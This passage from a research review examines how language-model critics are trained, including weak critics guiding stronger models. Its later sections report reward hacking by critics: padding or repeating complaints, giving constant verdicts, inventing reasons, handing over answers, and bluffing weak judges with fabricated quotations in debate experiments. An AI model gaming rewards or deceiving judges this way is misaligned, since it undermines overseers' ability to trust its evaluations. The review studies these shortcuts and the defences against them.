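The logarithm gives the critic a larger reward for improving scores that are already high. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. However, the starting score *s* cancels out under GRPO, as it does in other rewards for improvement, so the logarithm only strengthens the preference for perfect scores over nearly perfect ones. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 is 20% of the range in plain scores and 39% after the logarithm. Replacing the logarithm with the plain difference lowered the 4-billion-parameter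 actor's final score from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld.

To test for staleness, the researchers froze the critic and left everything else unchanged:

| Actor and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
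| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

ECHO beat training without a critic in every test, by 7.3 points on average for the smaller actor and 4.9 for the larger. It took 11% to 25% more time. With the frozen critic, both actors scored slightly worse on average than with no critic, entirely because of much lower scores on SciWorld.

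This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the critic go out of date, though. The critic starts as an ordinary language model, and the paper describes no critic training before the freeze, so the frozen critic seems to have been untrained. The gap therefore combines the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of keeping it up to date. A cleaner test would train the critic alongside the actor for the first third of the run and then freeze it.

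The training curves are more suggestive of staleness. On WebShop, the actor with the frozen critic did well early on but improved more slowly later. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, and plotted the diagnoses by similarity. The typical failures changed clearly on WebShop and DeepSearch, but overlapped more between phases on ALFWorld and SciWorld. Yet the frozen critic did by far the most harm on SciWorld, so changing errors can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that off-target advice does more damage in long, complex tasks, where the actor may rely on it too much.

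ECHO's critic adapted to the actor. On WebShop, the share of its critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9% during training, while the share that pinpointed an error rose from 13% to 42%. Early in training, a critique raised the score of a second attempt by 5.7 points more than retrying without one did, and late in training by 7.3 points more. Some of that increase may be due to the actor, which fixed the problem named in the critique 75% of the time early on and 95% of the time later. Repeating the measurement with a frozen critic would have directly tested whether a critic becomes less useful as the actor changes.

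Kim and colleagues alternated updates of the critic and the actor on writing tasks, and controlled better for the amount of training. Their alternating method outperformed their single-stage one with the same number of training questions. But the actor also learned from fresh examples of its own writing in each round, so the improvement may not all come from a more up-to-date critic.

ECHO doesn't show that a critic can keep up with a changing actor using only its own judgement, because the environment's score determines both models' rewards and the critic reads that score before writing its critique. ECHO acknowledges that a faulty score would mislead both models.

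### Moving a critic to a stronger actor

Xie and colleagues paired their CTRL critic, which had learned by helping Qwen2.5-Coder pass unit tests, with GPT-4o. The figures below are Pass@1, the share of problems for which the final program passes every test, averaged over five runs:

| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no critique | 7.88% | 30.54% | 77.83% |
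| GPT-4o, no critique | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| GPT-4o, untrained Qwen critic | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o, criticising itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| GPT-4o, CTRL critic | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |
| GPT-4o, CTRL critic, five rounds | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

GPT-4o was much stronger than the critic's base model only on CodeContests, so that benchmark best tests whether a weaker critic can help a stronger model. On it, the CTRL critic's critiques helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own did. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic worked better than the trained one, and on MBPP+ the results barely changed.

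The critic's skill seems to have transferred almost fully on CodeContests. After one round of critique, GPT-4o repaired 6.3% of its wrong programs and broke 12.4% of its correct ones, compared with 5.1% and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The net gain was smaller with GPT-4o (2.4 points against 3.9), mainly because it had more correct programs to break.

By Reitich's rule, a critic that repairs 6.3% of wrong answers and breaks 12.4% of correct ones would lower the accuracy of any actor that is right more than about a third of the time. But these rates depend on the problems, and on MBPP+ the critic broke only about 0.5% of GPT-4o's correct programs.

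In this case the actor, GPT-4o, knew more about programming than the critic, and the critic had learned from unit tests which advice works. GPT-4o received no test results during the evaluation, so the critic had learned something that carried over to new problems. But it had learned this on the same kind of task, where unit tests provided a reliable check.

*DeepCritic* (2025) reports a larger difference in size, with a 7-billion-parameter critic raising the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter actor on MATH500 from 77.0% to 82.0%. However, the critic had first been trained to imitate the actor's own critiques, filtered to agree with human labels, and then trained on 40,700 more human-labelled examples. Size is also a poor measure of a model's strength. Another 7-billion-parameter critic, a reasoning model, raised the actor's accuracy to 83.4%, but it often wrote the correct answer into its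 critique.

A critic helps a new actor more when it has learned something that actor lacks. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to advise a cheap actor and then moved them to expensive ones. In one task, the actor calculated a tax bill, the advisor commented and the actor revised. With GPT-4.1 mini, the actor used in training, accuracy was 64.8% without advice, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one. The same trained advisor then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 tax returns.

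Another advisor gave advice before the actor translated from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to GPT-5 already having most of the knowledge the advisor provided. Training an advisor brought no significant gain on MATH-500, where it had little knowledge to add even for GPT-4o mini. In each case the advisor learned from rewards based on known answers.

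On writing tasks, which have no known answers, Kim and colleagues tested how much a critic loses by training with a different actor. They trained three copies of one critic, each with its own actor, and then used all three to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B:

| Actor the critic trained with | Qwen3-8B's gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 |

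The two critics trained with other actors achieved 63% and 76% of the gain of the critic trained with the matching actor. Both did worse than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters (+3.08), while the matching critic did better. Kim and colleagues also gave identical critiques to smaller and larger actors, and the larger ones followed the advice more closely and improved more. A stronger actor may therefore gain more from the same critique, even though it has fewer errors to fix.

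Related models seem to make more of the same errors. *CritICL* (2026) guides models of 70 billion parameters or more with a record of how smaller models fail, and this helps more when the smaller and larger models come from the same family. A critic from the actor's family may recognise the actor's typical errors, but it is also more likely to share the actor's weaknesses.

### A small critic for a large coding agent

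In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to guide coding agents with up to about 200 billion. The agent has up to 150 steps to fix a problem in a software project. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the record so far, checks it for 12 types of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and gives a sentence or two of general guidance. The critic is instructed not to suggest code or commands. After step 100, it is also instructed to recommend submitting any work that addresses the problem.

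Claude Opus 4.6 provided the training examples by criticising two other agents' work on 500 tasks, and the small critics learned to imitate it. In a further stage, the 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each point, Opus picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the critic to prefer the best. The same critic then guided six agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Solved alone | Solved with untrained critic | Solved with trained critic | Submitted alone | Submitted with trained critic |
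|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Every agent improved with the critic, including five that had played no part in the training, but for different reasons. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B both solved about 14 percentage points more of the problems. With the critic, GLM went from submitting 36% of its runs to 79%, but the share of its submissions that were correct fell from 60% to 45%, so the critic mainly got it to finish. GPT-OSS-120B had already been submitting nearly everything, and its share of correct submissions rose from 21% to 35%, which is better evidence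 that the guidance improved the agent's work.

With guidance from the 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next-80B also took fewer steps, and the average cost per problem fell from $0.08 to $0.03, even with the critic's cost included.

Gandhi and colleagues justify the rule against concrete suggestions with a test in which Opus itself was the critic. Opus raised Qwen3-32B from 8.8% to 26.8% when limited to general guidance, and to 40.6% when allowed to give detailed suggestions, but in the second case the agent was often copying. More than 30% of the lines in the agent's solution came straight from Opus in 23 of 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 under the rule. For a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, the rule made little difference (13.8% with it, 12.6% without). The rule also didn't keep out all specifics, since one critique by a trained critic named the faulty file and line number.

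Gandhi and colleagues didn't use tests to select the training critiques, and they kept critiques of failed runs. But the critic's knowledge came from Opus, a far more capable model than the agents it helped. The result therefore shows that a small critic can pass on a strong model's advice cheaply, but not that weak models can supervise strong ones when no stronger teacher exists.

### Training a stronger model on a weak critic's comments

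*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* argues most directly that a weak model may be able to suggest a useful direction for revision even when it can't solve the problem or judge the answer.

The first experiments involve no training. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised answers by Phi-4 (14 billion). After revision, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% by itself.

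These experiments don't include revision without a critique, so some or all of the gains may come from having a second attempt. The paper also reports a much larger gain on GPQA Diamond, from 83.8% to 90.4%, when a question counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right. But 16 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time. So critiques could raise this score just by making the answers more varied, and a user without an answer key couldn't tell which of the 16 to trust.

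The second part of the paper trains the stronger model:

1. The strong model answers each question eight times, and the weak model criticises each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer. A critique passes the filter only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. The strong model reads its original answer again with the critique in view. At each token, this gives a set of probabilities for what should come next.
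4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the critique towards those with it, so that the model can benefit from the advice without seeing it.

The process repeats with new answers and new critiques, which helps keep the feedback current although the critic never changes.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, which was both its best and its final score. The science experiment was less successful. It used Qwen3-4B with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, 129 training questions and 121 test questions. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The final figure, a gain of about one question, is a fairer estimate because choosing the best point in training requires the test answers.

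Here the strong model writes the corrections and the answer check filters the critiques, so the weak critic may contribute little. If an answer was already right and stays right, a vague critique of it passes the correctness check, and only the judgement of usefulness can remove it. The paper doesn't test replacing every critique with "check your answer again", or training the model directly on its own correct answers, so the gains can't be credited to weak supervision.

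### What would count as evidence where no check exists?

A convincing test would need hard problems whose answers the researchers know but withhold from training. The critic could learn on easier problems with an answer check, then help the actor on the hard ones. The researchers would use the withheld answers only for the final measurement, not to reward, filter or choose a stopping point. The actor would have to be better than the critic at the hard problems, and no stronger model could write or judge the critiques.

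The results would also need a floor, which is the same actor revising without a critique, and a ceiling, which is that actor revising with a critic trained on the hard problems' answers. If the actor scored 52% at the floor, 58% with the weak critic and 62% at the ceiling, the weak critic would have achieved 6 ÷ 10 = 60% of the possible gain. Another group should receive critiques written for other answers, as in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, to check that the content matters. If the actor or critic keeps training on the hard problems, the experiment should continue well past the point where the reward looks good, because models can take a while to learn to exploit a weak judge.

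No study described here meets all of these conditions. When CTRL's critic was tested with GPT-4o on CodeContests, it was the weaker model and the evaluation had no answer check, but the critic had been trained on competition problems with full tests. Kim and colleagues used no answer check, but their judge was many times larger than both the critic and the actor. Kenton and colleagues withheld the true answers in their debate experiment, but the critic was the same model as the solver, so the weak party was the judge.

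## What shortcuts do critics learn under these rewards?

None of the usual training rewards measures the quality of a critique directly, so a critic can often score well without being any good. Some of the resulting shortcuts have turned up in training, while others are mostly a theoretical worry:

| What earns the reward | Cheapest way to score well | Seen in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming known errors | List every complaint that might match | Yes, in models that compare two answers |
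| Right verdicts | Always give the commoner verdict, or invent the reasons | Near-constant verdicts mostly before reinforcement learning; flawed reasons often |
| Successful corrections | Solve the task and write out the answer | Yes in tutoring models, with little data on critics |
| Approval from a judge | Exaggerate small faults or make things up | Yes, in debate |

### Listing everything

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues rewarded models for making the same points as a human critique. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also makes. Extra comments don't lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance got worse, though the paper gives no figures for the drop.

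Recall had looked like a good choice because it agreed with the team's hand marking on 46 of 49 critiques, more than any alternative measure. But the models that wrote those critiques had not yet learned to exploit recall, so the test couldn't show how well it would agree with hand marking during training.

The team switched to F1, which accounts for precision as well as recall, and compared only the main arguments. Suppose a human critique makes two points. A model that makes three comments, including both of those points, has an F1 of 0.8. If it adds 17 irrelevant comments, its F1 falls to 0.18, although its recall is still perfect.

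This worked for a while, but late in longer training runs the model began repeating identical comments, and its responses became extremely long. Its reward for matching human critiques kept rising, while its reward for choosing the better answer fell.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition increased the reward. The scoring model may have counted each repeat as another match. If one of three comments matches one of the human's two points, F1 is 0.4, which is below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. Stating the matching comment five times would make five of seven comments match and raise F1 to 0.59.

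To fix this, they told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first, but they don't report a comparison with and without this check. They did test another safeguard, rewarding a good critique only when the model also chooses the right answer. Without it, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 62.8% instead of 63.4%, and the match with human critiques stalled or declined late in training.

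A developer can also charge for false complaints directly. If naming a recorded error earns 1 and any other complaint costs *c*, a complaint with probability P of matching the record is worth making when

P > c ÷ (1 + c).

If a match with a recorded error earns 1 point and a miss has no penalty, any complaint that might match is worth making. With a penalty of 0.25, a complaint is worth making only if its chance of matching is above 20%, and with a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 67%. But a high penalty is risky if the record of errors is incomplete. If 40% of the real errors are missing from it, even a complaint that is certainly true has on average only a 60% chance of matching, so a penalty of 2 would teach the critic not to make it.

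*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores critiques of mathematical proofs against expert annotations and includes false complaints in the score. The same scoring instructions supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Complaints about steps after the first fatal error don't count as false, which is fair because it's hard to say what is right or wrong once a proof has broken down. But this also lets a critic that has found the fatal error add almost any complaint about later steps without penalty.

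### Giving the common verdict

If every answer in the training data contains a planted error, a critic can earn the full verdict reward by always reporting an error, without reading the answer. If half of the answers are correct, always reporting an error earns only 50% of that reward, and so does always approving.

The mix of faulty and correct answers matters even for a critic that has learned to distinguish them somewhat. A critic that rejects 70% of faulty answers and accepts 60% of correct ones is right 65% of the time on a balanced set, compared with 50% for a constant guess. If 90% of the answers are faulty, the critic is right 69% of the time, but rejecting every answer is right 90% of the time, so training pushes the critic to reject everything.

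This habit may be hard to undo with GRPO, which needs differences in reward to learn from. Once a critic gives the same verdict every time, adding correct answers teaches it nothing unless it occasionally dissents, so the balance has to be right from the start. (Cao and He discourage near-constant scores more directly, by requiring a gap between the critic's scores for passing and failing programs.)

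A critic can also guess the type of error. Gandhi and colleagues tested one untrained critic on coding agents, and 330 of the 354 errors it flagged were the same complaint about insufficient checking, usually with advice to run the test script. A critic could learn the same habit if one kind of planted error dominated its training data.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, looked for this kind of shortcut. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to criticise each step of its own mathematics as it worked. It first imitated critiques by GPT-5, then received a reward for the right verdict on its final answer:

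| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The imitation-trained model approved nearly everything, and the verdict reward made it approve less. The final model flagged 21% of the answers it judged and 23% of the steps. Xu, Lan and colleagues correctly concluded that it had not collapsed into a single verdict, but it still flagged fewer than half as many answers as it should have. About 46% of the answers were wrong, when their results are weighted by the size of each benchmark.

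A model that judges its own work could make its verdicts more accurate by writing answers that are obviously wrong. Their method also prevents this shortcut by applying the verdict reward only to the words of the critique, not to the solution.

Even a critic with accurate verdicts can make up its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

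1 − |critic's score − expert's score|.

As they point out, a critic could score a flawed proof correctly and collect the full reward while describing problems that don't exist. (It could also hedge. If all three scores were equally common, always answering 0.5 would earn 0.67 on average, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0 or always answering 1.)

One solution was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the critic lists are real and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The critic's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so the critic could earn nothing for a correct score if it had invented the problems.

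The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so a critic that had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's errors would show the same gain. Later training rounds offer some indirect reassurance. In those rounds, the critic and repeated meta-verification replaced human labelling of new proofs, and Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement.

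Rewarding only the verdict can also make critiques bland. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the better answer, its critiques of a validation set contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs. Critiques from a model that was also rewarded for matching human critiques contained 4,436. The first model often used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the second more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The first model earned full reward for a right choice whatever its critique said, so it got no extra reward for being specific.

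### Handing over the answer

A critic can earn a correction reward by solving the problem itself and telling the actor what to write. The reward then measures how well the critic solves problems. This may be fine if the user only wants right answers, but it defeats the purpose if they need to know what was wrong with the original answer.

Some methods don't try to separate the two skills. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the "critic" reads several models' answers and then gives its own. It is rewarded most for being right when the others are wrong. A correct answer from the critic has an advantage of 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 if a quarter of the others' answers are right, but only 0.2 if 90% of them are.

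The best measurement of this shortcut comes from tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to tutor a simulated student, played by another language model, in mathematics. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if any judge found that the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful. A separate model then measured how often the tutor gave the solution away:

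| Penalty | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty for giving away the solution, the trained tutor did so in nine out of ten conversations. Even the smallest penalty prevented most of these cases and lowered student success by only about five points.

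Leaking the answer still increases the critic's reward if it raises the student's chance of success by more than the penalty. Suppose a student succeeds 95% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after a good hint. Telling the answer adds 0.35 to the average reward before the penalty, so a penalty of 0.5 makes the hint the better choice. On a harder problem, where a hint leads to success only 20% of the time, telling the answer adds 0.75, which is more than the penalty. With a penalty above 1, leaking lowers the reward on every problem, as long as the judges notice it. The results in the table broadly fit this pattern, although those for penalties of 1.0 and 1.25 suggest a fair amount of noise.

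One of the critics compared in *DeepCritic* often wrote the correct answer into its critique. There is little published evidence on how often critics trained with a correction reward do the same. Xie and colleagues found that programs changed more after critiques by their trained critic than after those by the untrained one. They took this as a sign that the trained critic was more willing to recommend a redesign, but programs would also change more if the critic dictated a whole new program.

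The test with GPT-4o is indirect evidence that the critic wasn't just supplying its own programs. GPT-4o did better on the CodeContests problems with the critic's help, even though it was already much better at them than the critic's base model. If the critic had only been handing over its own solutions, GPT-4o would probably have done worse. But training might have made the critic a better programmer, so it would help to know how many of the problems it could solve alone after training.

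Researchers sometimes restrict what a critique may contain. *No More Stale Feedback* instructs its critic to give only one or two high-level suggestions and no praise. When Gandhi and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.6's critiques to general guidance, the coding agent almost stopped copying from them but also solved fewer problems. Much of the benefit of the detailed critiques had therefore probably come from copying.

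Another approach is to penalise a helper's text if it makes the right answer too easy to predict. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) does this for a model that rewrites questions to make them easier to solve. A judge model measures the right answer's perplexity, which is lower when the answer is easier to predict. If a two-token answer has a probability of 1% before the rewrite and 25% after it, its perplexity falls from 10 to 2. The penalty applies when perplexity falls by a large enough proportion. Such a penalty would be harder to apply to critiques, because a precise diagnosis also makes the right answer easier to predict.

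Training with a weak actor wouldn't prevent the shortcut, since even a weak model can copy the corrected answer from a critique. An actor stronger than the critic should work better, because the critic's own answer would often be worse than what the actor could produce from a good hint. One could test for the shortcut directly by deleting any corrected answers from the critiques and measuring how much of the actor's improvement remains.

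### Winning over the judge

When a critic is rewarded for a judge's approval, it may learn to be convincing rather than right. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic, Bob, learned to make some good objections, such as pointing out skipped steps in the solution. It also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

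The problem got worse with a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to answer in under fifty words. Bob relied mostly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques even as the solver became more accurate.

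The word limits kept the debate balanced with the standard judge, but they didn't stop Bob from bluffing the weaker judge. They also can't ensure that a short critique is honest.

Training against an opponent may help more. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this on questions about long texts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges answered more accurately when the models had been trained to win debates, but not when the models had been trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

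How the judge uses a critique also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's position instead of summarising it. *RLAC* (2025) goes further by using an external validator to provide ground-truth feedback in a contest between a critic and a text generator. The critic should then gain nothing from an empty objection, however well written, but the method works only where such a validator exists.

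*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found no clear sign that optimizing a critic makes it more misleading. The study selected the most successful of up to 20 attempts at each of 10 programming questions. Without a critic, selecting from more attempts made the solver more successful with the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's arguments as well raised accuracy slightly further, but the gain was not statistically significant. But picking the best of 20 samples optimizes a critic much less than thousands of training steps would, and it can't teach the critic a trick it never tries.

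### Which defences work?

The simplest defence is to include enough correct answers in the training data. Verdicts improved when Yang, Wang and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers. Correct answers also make invented problems easier to detect, because any serious problem a critic reports in a correct answer is probably false. But including them doesn't stop a critic from giving the right verdict on a faulty answer for a made-up reason.

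Penalties for drifting from the starting model are common, but it is less certain how well they prevent these shortcuts. They do little to stop a critic from exaggerating a habit it already has. If the starting critic rejects 60% of answers, always rejecting adds only log(1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.51 of drift, which lowers the reward by 0.05 when β is 0.1. Strange text should incur a larger penalty because the starting model would seldom write it. But Wang and colleagues trained with a drift penalty, and their model still learned to repeat itself. This may be because language models assign high probability to repetition once it has started, so each further repeat adds little to the penalty.

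Combining several rewards often helps, as Tang and colleagues found with verdicts and corrections, but how they are combined matters. If a developer adds two rewards together, a critic can neglect one and still do well on the other. Shao and colleagues avoided this by multiplying them. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their data. They found that rewarding critique quality on that part and only choices on the rest did worse than rewarding only choices throughout, and they blamed the inconsistency between the two kinds of reward. They eventually solved this with a second model that predicted the missing rewards, which they had to keep updating because a frozen version became less accurate as the critiques changed.

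Testing a critic on natural errors kept out of training can reveal a shortcut that the training reward hides, though it doesn't prevent one. In the failed second round of SPC, the game between a planter and a critic, the critic was winning most of its games, so the results didn't show a problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues could see that training on those games had made the critic worse only because they also tested it on steps from real solutions that people had already labelled.
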